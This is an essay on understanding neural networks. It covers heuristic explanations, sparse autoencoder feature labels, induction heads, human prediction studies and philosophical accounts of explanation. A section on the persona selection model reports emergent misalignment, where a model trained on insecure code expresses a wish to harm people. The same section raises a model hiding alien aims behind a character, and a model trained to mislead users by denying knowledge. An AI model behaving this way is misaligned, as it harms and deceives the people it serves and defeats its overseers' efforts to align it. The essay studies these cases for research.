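The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Proving that something has no structure is especially hard. People estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random, although mathematicians consider a proof out of reach. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, using what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated and revise the estimate when someone points out a relation. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees had.

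The small network shows how such an estimate works. Suppose we want the average output when each input is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sum of the inputs has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. If we assume the sum follows a bell curve, the average of h2 is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, or 0.163. The estimated average output is therefore 1 − 2 · 0.163 = 0.674. The true average is 2/3. We would need to run the network on nearly a thousand random inputs to get this close on average. But the estimate isn't a proof, because the bell curve is only an assumption and the calculation doesn't limit how far off the estimate could be.

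Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed a much more refined version in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their methods approximate the spread of activity in the first layer, then use the weights to calculate how each later layer changes it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units (about 330,000 weights), the best methods had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than random sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

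These networks had random weights and had learned nothing, so the result is little help in understanding how to explain a skill. Trained networks are still a challenge for the method. But the researchers conjecture that, given a record of the training, reasoning from a network's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating what it does.

ARC also proposed a measure of how complete an explanation is, called surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have gone either way, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Comparing the gates in the circuit's two halves shows that one half computes the opposite of the other. Since the circuit outputs "true" if either half does, none of its outputs is surprising any more. It takes 23 yes-or-no observations to establish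 that the halves are opposites, so the total falls to 23 bits. By ARC's standard, people fully understand a trained network when the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into training it.

Very few networks meet this standard. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), the largest network that the researchers more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had failed with a network of 432 weights, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They knew roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. For instance, one keeps track of the largest of the numbers before the latest one. They also built a better network by hand using the same idea. But they couldn't use what they knew to estimate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

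Gross and colleagues studied larger networks, with 8,300 weights, but their task was easier and they only wanted a useful guarantee. ARC hopes algorithms will produce its estimates. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

### Compression that a person can use

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description in their mind. A fellow student of his once memorised a long proof in logic for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A logician remembers only the main idea and some general methods, and can rebuild the rest.

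Wilkenfeld takes his measure of length from statistics, where researchers add the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For the small network, "the output rises with the sum to a peak of 1 and then falls equally fast" is a short description from which a person can work out any number of outputs. A list of a thousand inputs and their outputs is long and doesn't cover inputs that aren't on it.

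Like Wilkenfeld, Gross and colleagues value getting a lot from a little, but Wilkenfeld counts what a person keeps in mind, while they count a computer's operations. They leave the general argument behind each program out of the proof's length because it is far shorter than the calculation. Yet this argument is the part people can follow, since nobody will read through two million operations.

A computer might therefore find a proof strategy that needs only a few thousand operations but rests on a general argument that nobody understands. Judged by its operation count, the proof would be excellent, but it would not help anyone understand the network better.

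Wilkenfeld discusses a similar problem about the Sheffer stroke, a symbol that can replace "and", "or" and "not". If A | B means "not both A and B", then exclusive or is

(A | (A | B)) | (B | (A | B)).

A logic with only this symbol is more economical, but most people find it harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that compression counts only if it is of a kind the person can use, and most people can only memorise formulas like this one. The same condition would rule out the computer's proof. But whether a proof is short enough then depends on who is reading it, so counting its operations is not enough to decide.

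The operation count seems better suited to grading explanations than to measuring whether people understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use compact proofs this way, to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

### Predicting well without a proof

Anyone who knows that Gross and colleagues' networks pick the largest of four numbers can predict their answers 99.92 per cent of the time, on average, without a proof or any knowledge of attention. If predicting a network's answers is enough to count as understanding it, the proofs seem unnecessary.

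On Wilkenfeld's account, this person understands something, since "it picks the largest" is a very short description that yields millions of correct answers. But he also requires the information to be of a kind useful in the context. If people want to know how the network finds the largest number, or which sequences it gets wrong, the description doesn't help them. Like Beisbart, he gives little credit to someone who only gets predictions by running a computer.

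Wilkenfeld's examples also count against making proof a requirement. He is fairly confident about what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, because he knows a few principles of supply and demand. He can't prove what will happen, but it would be odd to say he doesn't understand it. ARC's heuristic explanations, unlike guarantees, allow for this kind of understanding.

A person who can follow a proof can still work out which changes to the network would preserve the bound, which they couldn't do just by predicting the original network's outputs well. In the two-case proof, we can replace the weight of −2 with an unknown weight v. The first case stays the same, because h2 is 0. In the second case the output becomes s + v(s − 1), which equals 1 + (1 + v)(s − 1) and never exceeds 1 as long as v is −1 or lower. So the bound would still hold if the weight changed from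 −2 to −1.5, but not if it changed to −0.5.

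## Does placing a network under a familiar type help people predict it?

Anyone who hears that a network picks the largest of four numbers can predict nearly all its answers, because they already know what picking the largest involves. But this case was easy because the researchers had chosen the task and the network did little else. Nobody chose the tasks of most parts of a language model, so researchers have to look at examples, guess each part's type, and test the guess on new examples.

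### Labels from the strongest examples

Many of these guesses are about the features that sparse autoencoders find. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's activity from only a few features at a time, so any one piece of text activates very few of them.

To label a feature, people or language models look at the texts that activate it most and name what these have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave the language model GPT-4.1 the 40 strongest examples of each feature, with 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of surrounding text, and asked it for an explanation. Labelling 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for checking the labels.

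A label such as "sports statistics" leads people to expect that the feature will be active on a table of batting averages and inactive on a recipe. Researchers check such expectations in several ways:

- Sorting old text. For *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a language model received a label and 25 passages, 10 that had activated the feature strongly and 15 chosen at random, and had to tell them apart.
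- Trying new text. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), a language model writes one sentence that should activate the feature and another that should not. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool that lets people do this themselves, with a sports-statistics feature as an example.
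- Turning the feature up. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a judge reads three sets of continuations and has to pick the set that the model wrote while the researchers were amplifying the feature.

Sorting is the weakest check, because random passages rarely include borderline cases. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a user exploring a language model's superhero features who found one that responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules. The label "fictional heroes" would probably do well on random passages, and only someone who thought to try Hercules would discover that it was too broad.

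The small network shows what people miss when they look only at the inputs that activate a unit most. With on/off inputs, h1 and h2 are both most active when both inputs are on, so a researcher would give them the same label, "both inputs are on". The label fits h2, but h1 is also active, at half strength, when only one input is on. Someone relying on the label would expect removing h1 to change only the row with both inputs on, but it changes three of the four rows.

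### Heads that copy

Researchers also recognise circuits that turn up in one network after another. The best known is probably the induction head. Each layer of a transformer has one or more attention heads, and each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on. Suppose the text so far is this random list:

fig, lamp, rope, seven, fig

If "lamp" followed "fig" earlier in a text, a model with an induction head will tend to predict "lamp" when "fig" appears again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how two layers produce this behavior. In the first, a head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "lamp" also carries "fig". In the second, the induction head at the final "fig" finds the position carrying a matching "fig" and raises the probability of "lamp". One layer isn't enough, because the position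 of "lamp" initially carries nothing that matches the second "fig".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the induction head, a type of attention head, by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to whatever followed the current token earlier, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The tokens are random so that the model can't get the answer from knowing which words usually go together. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) scores each half of the definition separately. A head gets 1 for matching if it always attends to the right place, and 1 for copying if it perfectly promotes the token it attends to.

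Someone who recognises an induction head will expect the model to continue a repeated sequence that wasn't in its training data, and to do this less well if the head is removed. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports early results in which removing these heads also eliminated most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The paper also reports that when other researchers removed heads one by one, starting with the lowest copying scores, copying declined almost steadily from the first removal. Nearly every head seems to copy a little, so a high copying score doesn't identify a separate type.

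Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found another kind of head that copies whole words or phrases by meaning, whereas the familiar kind copies token by token. When they ablated the token-level heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense, as the label suggests, but they could still paraphrase meaningful text. Someone who thought of the familiar heads as *the* copying part would have expected the models to fail there too. The type gave good predictions for random sequences, which researchers had used to define it, and poorer ones for the text people actually give to language models.

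Knowing the two steps lets people predict more than the name alone does. For example, they can predict that removing the first-layer head would disable the induction head above it, even though the induction head would be intact.

### Can people guess what a unit responds to?

In most of these checks a language model makes the predictions, but experiments on vision networks have tested people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used InceptionV1, the network with the curve circuit. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine images that activated some part of the network strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

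Participants were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images, which a computer had adjusted to activate the part as strongly as possible. With no examples, they were right close to 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Only ten people took part in the first experiment, but a second with 23 had similar results, and specialists did no better than laypeople.

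This is close to a pure test of Churchland's idea because participants knew nothing about the weights. They formed a type from the examples and recognised a new case of it, and their predictions were good.

Borowski and colleagues had deliberately made the task easy, however, by also taking the two new photographs from the extremes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on nine networks with more than 1,900 participants to find out whether the parts of a network were easier to interpret if it was larger or trained on more images. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets had between about a million and 400 million images. Participants scored about 80 per cent on all of them when the examples were photographs, and none of the newer networks was easier to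 interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs. In the least extreme version, the strongly activating photograph activated the unit more than about 99% of the others did. Accuracy still fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. The researchers checked whether these photographs formed a separate group that activated the units for some other reason, and found no sign of one. Participants had apparently learned what the most extreme cases looked like but not how far the type extended, which is the mistake a person would make with h1.

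Even the easy version may have overstated people's understanding. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it with two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs that ranked near the middle, which should have told participants almost nothing. Participants still got 60.0 per cent right for the first network and 53.6 per cent for the second, apparently by working out from the weakly activating examples what the unit did *not* respond to. In the 2023 study, participants had got 83 per cent right for the first network and 80 per cent for the second. Measured from the new baselines, the second network is the more readable, with a gain of about 26 percentage points compared with 23 for the first.

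Colin and colleagues devised two tests that participants couldn't pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where they thought it would be active in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six networks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a network trained in the older way, on labeled images, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of the same size. A network's performance at its own tasks didn't predict how readable its features were. Features active in a small area of the image were easier to read than diffuse ones, although six networks are very few for finding correlations.

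Participants also rated their confidence when they described a feature. Of the six networks, they were most confident about DINOv2, although their clicks were least accurate for it and they agreed least about what its features were. The confidence ratings alone would have made DINOv2 look like the best understood network.

### Explaining an output by a similar case

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a network's final answers. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. One, called a prototype, was a known case that resembled the new one, such as an earlier review. Another, called LIME, listed the words or facts that counted most for and against the answer. The fifth combined the other four.

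In one test, 32 undergraduates studied examples of a network's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions a second time. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's answer and predicted how it would answer a changed version of the case, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Philosophers use the ability to answer this kind of what-if question as a mark of understanding.

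Seeing similar cases raised people's accuracy on the what-if questions by 9.5 percentage points, from about 63 per cent, but did not help them predict new cases. LIME improved people's predictions by about 11 points for the census data and hardly at all for the reviews. These were the only reliable gains among twenty comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

The individual items suggest when a similar case helps. The network had classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The changed version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the funny moment. The explanation showed a similar case, another grudging review that turned favourable after a "but", and marked "but" and "funny" as the important words. Of the six people who saw this explanation or the LIME one, five correctly predicted that the answer would stay positive, up from three. In another item,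 "a bittersweet film" became "a teary film", along with some other changes, and the answer switched to negative. The explanation showed a similar review but marked no words as important. People could see that the two reviews were alike but not which similarity mattered, and none of the explanations improved their predictions.

The type was also correct by design, because Hase and Bansal got these explanations by building networks that classify each case by the most similar stored one. People who call an ordinary network "a device that compares cases" also risk being wrong about its type.

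Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, but their ratings didn't predict whether they would get the what-if question right. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, yet it produced no reliable gain.

More recently, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) ran a similar test with features of the language model GPT-2. In it, 24 specialists read labels for features and wrote phrases that should or should not activate them. Some labels were in ordinary English and others in a stricter notation. The researchers chose 12 features whose labels were already accurate, so the study tests whether people can use accurate labels, not how common such labels are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and concluded that differences in their aims and set-up make it hard to judge how effective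 sparse autoencoders are. It assesses separately whether a feature means something to people, reflects how the model works, and is useful for changing what the model does. A feature may do well on the first and badly on the others.

### The "reasoning" features

Several teams had reported features for reasoning. They picked out features that were much more active on text in which a model works through a problem step by step than on ordinary text. When they amplified such features, the models produced longer reasoning. The label "reasoning" therefore fit the text the teams had already examined and, in a way, the effects of amplification.

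Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many of these features responded to wording rather than to reasoning. Step-by-step texts often contain words such as "wait" and "let", whatever the problem is about. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and text collection, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This alone raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination.

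They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely. Another language model guessed what each feature responded to, then tried to write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to reword real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. It had up to ten rounds to find these counterexamples, and it found both kinds for every feature. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

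A simplified model that Ma and colleagues analyse gives a mathematical reason to expect this. In the model, the pressure to use few features subtracts the same amount from the strength of every pattern and sets anything weaker than that amount to 0. Suppose the amount is 0.5. A cue such as "wait", which always activates the same pattern with strength 2, is reduced to 1.5. Suppose the reasoning is just as strong overall but takes so many forms that it is spread evenly over 25 patterns. Each pattern then has strength 0.4, because 25 × 0.4² = 2², so all 25 are set to 0 and the autoencoder misses the reasoning even though it was present.

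The standard was strict, because an opponent that kept looking for exceptions would also have failed a feature that followed reasoning fairly well but not perfectly. Ma and colleagues also allow that a model's reasoning may be spread over many features. Still, people who trusted the label would have made wrong predictions about ordinary text containing "wait" and about plainly worded reasoning. They might also have expected amplifying the features to improve the model's answers. In a small trial with three of the features, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was 26.7 per cent without amplification, stayed the same when one feature was amplified, and fell to 20 and 10 per cent with the other two.

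People found the label convincing because they had chosen the features using the same contrast they later took as evidence for the label. Inserting a single "wait" into a recipe would have tested the label better than any number of additional step-by-step solutions.

### Treating a model as a person

Most people who use a chatbot have never heard of features. They predict what it will do much as they predict what other people will do.

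The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which people treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer can't follow its program, but they can foresee many of its moves by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing's behaviour from physics or from what its designers built it to do. He thought the stance was justified wherever it reliably gives good predictions, and that anything people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs. Many philosophers reject the second claim, but the first gives a clear test of when the stance is justified.

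In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 sets, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

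For most randomly paired questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's expectations about the other. When people did revise their estimates, the revisions were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict them. A wrong answer about chemistry lowered expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy had no effect on expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers generally changed people's minds more than right ones, especially when the question was easy. These patterns make sense when judging a person, since someone who can't name a colour probably can't do advanced chemistry.

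Language models did not always fit a familiar type. When people saw Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending, they became more confident that it could evaluate a short string of sums, but it got the sums wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of three football players as they swapped places, then failed on an almost identical question, which we would not expect of a person answering seriously.

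Such gaps can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. The second model's user may conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

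The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, predicting people's estimates instead of recruiting new participants. People's expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, best when users needed to be only 50 per cent confident before relying on an answer. GPT-4 came last when users needed to be 99 per cent confident because mistakes were very serious, but the differences at that level were tiny, with all eight scores between 0.379 and 0.392. These figures may no longer hold, because developers have since released far better models and people have had time to get used to them. People could still make the mistake behind the figures with any model whose strengths are distributed differently from a person's.

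### Predicting the character

Perhaps people mispredict chatbots because they have the wrong person in mind. In February 2026, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *The persona selection model* that a language model is more like an author than a person. In its first stage of training, it learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to represent the people and characters in that text. Later training turns it into a chatbot by refining one character, which they call the Assistant. They advise people to predict the chatbot by asking what the Assistant would do.

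They describe the later training as weighing evidence about the character. Each example of what the Assistant wrote makes some characters more plausible and others less so. They use this idea to explain a strange result called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write code with security flaws sometimes also expresses a wish to harm people. Invented numbers show how the explanation works.

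| Character | Plausibility before | Chance that this character would write the flaw | Plausibility after one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent helper | 98% | 1% | 61% |
| Careless programmer | 1.9% | 30% | 35% |
| Malicious programmer | 0.1% | 60% | 4% |

After five such examples, the malicious programmer would be the most plausible character, at 63 per cent. The same reasoning explains why the effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would then write it too. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names then gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

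A commenter on the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from people who mean well and don't know better, so if the model had not become malicious, that would also have seemed to support the theory. If the careless programmer had a 60 per cent chance of writing the flaw and the malicious one 30 per cent, five examples would lower the probability of the malicious character to about 0.2 per cent, which supports the objection. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since about a sixth of them insert a command that gives every user full access to a file. The author added that the theory only has to predict more malice than before, not that malice will be common. The commenter conceded that the result about birds was harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions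 made in advance.

That demand seems right, and one result comes close to meeting it. The post predicts that adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text would make the Assistant behave better. Another team found that models behaved better after training on more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse after training on more descriptions of badly behaved AI. The Anthropic researchers had finished the original draft of their post before that paper came out, but they had already tried similar training themselves, so they had some relevant evidence when they made the prediction.

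Studies of models' internal activity also support part of the theory. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity that control character traits, and some of the same patterns are active when a model processes text about people with those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that models represent emotions equally well before and after the later training, as one would expect if that training selects from what is already there. These findings are about where the Assistant comes from, and they don't show how well a person could predict a chatbot by thinking about its character. Nobody appears to have tested that the way Hase and Bansal tested explanations.

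Some behaviour doesn't look like any character's. Chatbots with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. One answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself in the same reply. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is portraying the Assistant badly, like an author who doesn't know the facts that a character should know. They may well be right, but the theory is less useful for prediction if people can't tell beforehand which questions will produce a bad portrayal. Someone reasoning from the Assistant's character would have confidently predicted correct answers to both of these questions.

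The researchers don't claim that the character explains everything. They describe a range of possibilities, from a model that has no aims apart from the character's to one with alien aims of its own that uses the character as a mask. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the value of several safety techniques depends on which is true. A model could also fall between these extremes, with a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose that developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice, a well-informed character who lies about this one subject. Or it might switch from Alice to Bob, a character who knows nothing of events after 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. No character would then be lying, but the user would still be misled.

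Someone who has seen only the denials could have either type in mind and still predict the next denial correctly. They could learn more by asking about the Olympics and the winner of the 2022 football World Cup in one question, because only Alice would know the second answer.

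## Are the three accounts rivals?

Suppose a student runs the small network with both inputs on, sees a 0 and asks why. Hempel would look for true statements, including a law, from which the 0 follows. A mechanist would look for what happens inside the running network, and Churchland would look for what happens in the student's brain once the 0 makes sense. All three could succeed, because a relation between statements, a structure in a machine and a state of a person are different things, and descriptions of them need not conflict.

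Craver thinks the word "explain" makes this easy to miss, because people use it with four kinds of subject. A teacher explains nerve impulses to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across a cell's membrane explains nerve impulses. So do the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 and, a little awkwardly, the mental picture someone forms from them. Craver tests for the difference by joining two subjects in one sentence. "The teacher and the ions explain nerve impulses" sounds like a joke, because the teacher describes the impulses while the ions produce them. "The student and the weight of −2 explain the output" fails for the same reason.

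Craver takes the sentence about the ions literally, so for him a weight could explain an output even if nobody ever found out. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, treats such sentences as shorthand and denies that they commit anyone to explanations that exist in the world. Bechtel and Abrahamsen are also mechanists, but they agree with Wright on this point because they think a mechanism explains nothing until someone represents it. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) adds that what people explain is, in the first instance, also a representation. The small network makes this plausible, because people who describe its behaviour as "exclusive or" want to know why both inputs together give 0, while people who describe it as a tent want to know why the line turns down at 1.

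### Expecting an event and placing it

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon developed a distinction that Alberto Coffa had drawn in 1977. On an epistemic conception, people explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. On an ontic conception, they explain it by showing how it fits into causal or lawful patterns that exist whether or not anyone knows about them. Hempel's account is the standard example of the epistemic conception, while Salmon and Craver defend the ontic one. Churchland's account is epistemic because it concerns the person who knows, but only in a looser sense, since activating a prototype is not an argument.

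Salmon was surprised to find both conceptions in Hempel's 1965 essay. Near the beginning, Hempel describes an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected. At the end, he writes that explanations show how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus" (a web of laws). Salmon suspected that Hempel had not noticed the difference. *The Epistemic and Ontic Conceptions of Scientific Explanation* (2017) argues that Hempel and Peter Railton, who defended the ontic side, were answering different questions and so disagreed less than Salmon thought.

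According to Salmon, the two conceptions seem to agree as long as the laws are deterministic. But an atom may decay in the next minute even though it was very unlikely to. Railton would accept an account of the decay that cites the law giving it that small chance, while Hempel would reject it because nobody should have expected the decay.

Chatbots raise the same problem, since they often choose the next word by a weighted draw. Suppose a network gives "tea" a probability of 90 per cent, "coffee" 8 per cent and "gravel" 2 per cent, and the draw picks "gravel". Anyone with the weights can derive the 2 per cent but not the word. On Hempel's view they can't explain why the word appeared, but on Railton's they can, by saying how the network arrived at 2 per cent and that the draw happened to pick "gravel". This assumes that the draw is truly random. Most computers only imitate chance, using a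 procedure that anyone could repeat from the same starting number, so the word could be derived after all.

### Where the accounts do conflict

Hempel requires an explanation to include a law, but the mechanists do not. Cummins names this choice in his title, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. The mechanists think a law only states what happens. Craver's example is Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for how easily ions cross a nerve cell's membrane at different voltages. The equations were surprisingly accurate, but Hodgkin and Huxley said the equations did not show how the membrane lets ions through. Biologists later found that the ions pass through channels that open and close.

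For non-negative inputs, the small network follows the equation y = 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the sum of the inputs. If this equation counts as a law derived from more basic ones, someone who uses it to derive the output 0 from the inputs 2 and 0 has explained that output by Hempel's standard. Craver would say they have only described the tent again. The two disagree about the same derivation, and Hodgkin and Huxley's verdict on their own equations favours Craver. Hempel could still answer that the equation explains the single output but itself needs further explanation.

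They also disagree about whether knowledge that nobody has put into words counts as understanding. An example is a technician's knack for saying how the small network's output will move if someone changes a weight. Churchland could call this understanding, whereas Hempel would have no argument to assess. Alison Hills, who requires that a person be able to restate the explanation, would have to deny that the technician understands. Some of this dispute is about the word "understanding", since the technician clearly knows something useful about the network but has no explanation to give a colleague.

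The disagreement about whether an explanation must be correct, which came up over phlogiston, is more fundamental. Craver imagines students who learn from a lecturer that black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses, and who repeat this in the exam. If the students know of no rival explanation, Churchland could pass them, while Hempel and the mechanists would fail them. The three accounts imply different grades for the same answer, so this disagreement can't be resolved by saying that they address different questions.

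### Proposals for joining them

Thagard and Litt (2008), in *Models of Scientific Explanation*, review computer models of how people explain things. Some deduce the event being explained from rules, some fit it to a schema (a stored pattern with blanks to fill), some calculate probabilities, and some use neural networks. They call all four kinds mechanistic, although the four rest on different assumptions about which parts and interactions matter in human thinking. They add their own neural model, in which patterns distributed across many units combine information from several senses.

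This shows that the same brain could deduce on one occasion and match a schema on another. But these are the mechanisms of the person who is explaining. A student who activates the wrong schema for the small network also does so by some mechanism, and a perfect model of that mechanism would not make the schema right.

According to van Eck (2015), in *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation, epistemically*, Phyllis Illari proposes that a good explanation must describe a mechanism in the world and must do so in a way that lets people understand how it works. Van Eck adds that researchers can do neither until they know what role each part plays. The two demands can conflict. A full list of weights describes a network more exactly than "the count minus twice the excess", but the short description is the one people can use.

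Recognizing a type may not amount to sketching a mechanism whose details can be filled in later. Stinson (2013) gives a reason for this doubt in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*. Psychologists who modelled attention as a filter refined their filter models without filling in cells and channels, whereas biologists did fill in those details for the nerve membrane. The filter models had never been incomplete descriptions of part of the brain. Similarly, "exclusive or" isn't an incomplete description of h1 and h2, since adding detail to the truth table would never produce them.

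Stinson suggests that some mechanisms are generic. A generic mechanism is the real-world counterpart of an abstract type, and all instances of the type share the power to produce certain effects. One of Stinson's examples is lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells damp down their neighbours, sharpening the differences between them. On this view, a neural network model of the brain can help explain how brains work without copying any particular brain, because it approximates a mechanism that many brains share.

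The induction head fits this idea well, because it works by the same two steps in language models with different weights. Someone who has learned the type from several cases can recognise a new one, as Churchland would expect. The type is an arrangement of parts, as the mechanists require, so they can also predict what removing the first-layer head will do. They could not predict anything about a network's parts from recognising "exclusive or".

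De Regt, Hills and Wilkenfeld connect the accounts differently, by treating understanding as the ability to use an explanation or a representation. On this view, derivations, diagrams of parts and prototypes are all tools, and someone who has them but can't use them may not understand anything. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reasoning that philosophers have meant by this ability: coming up with possible explanations, judging them, and using them to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

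Khalifa and colleagues also propose that different explanations of the same thing belong together to the extent that they jointly promote understanding. Suppose the weight of −2 became −3. Someone who knows only the tent can't predict the effect. Someone who knows only the parts can calculate any output as the count minus three times the excess, but has to repeat the calculation for each input. A person who knows both can see that the peak stays at 1 and that the far side falls twice as steeply, reaching 0 at a sum of 1.5.

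### How specific should a cause be?

If a mechanism can be generic, someone has to decide how much detail to leave out. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. Yablo calls a cause and its effect proportional if they meet four conditions:

- The cause is adequate, so in a case where it was missing, adding it would have brought about the effect.
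- It is enough, so the effect did not need any more detailed version of it.
- The effect is contingent on it, and would not have happened without it.
- The effect requires it, so a less detailed version would not have done.

Suppose a steel bolt in a bridge snaps suddenly, the jolt sets the bridge swinging, and it collapses. The bridge would have stood if the bolt had snapped slowly, but a zinc bolt that snapped suddenly would have done the same damage. The cause is therefore that the bolt snapped suddenly. "The bolt snapped" is not specific enough, and "the steel bolt snapped suddenly" is too specific. All three describe the same event, so choosing between them requires knowing what would have happened in other cases, which nobody could learn by examining the wreckage.

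To apply this to the small network, we can compare it with a twin that has both weights into h1 doubled and the weight out of h1 halved. The twin gives the same outputs and sorts the four on/off cases into the same three groups, but its hidden patterns are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 1) instead of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

When both inputs are on, the output is 0 because h1 adds 2 to it and h2 takes 2 away. The same happens in the twin, and the effect requires only that the two contributions cancel. The full list of weights is too specific an explanation, since the twin has different weights and also outputs 0. Even the hidden pattern (2, 1) is slightly too specific, because the twin has (4, 1). Saying that the network computes exclusive or brings in three other rows of the table that have no bearing on this output.

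The named type better explains a different effect. Suppose someone trains a single unit on the four rows and it never gets them all right. The starting weights don't matter, because it would have failed with any others too. It failed because the task was exclusive or, though that is a little too specific, since a single unit would also fail on the opposite table, with outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1. The proportional cause is that no straight line separates the cases that need a 1 from those that need a 0.

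The weights themselves matter for further learning. Suppose someone now trains the network and its twin on the case where both inputs are on, with a target output of 1. After one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, the original network's output for that case is 0.21 and the twin's is 0.31. Only their weights can account for this difference, since their outputs and their groupings of the cases were identical before the step.

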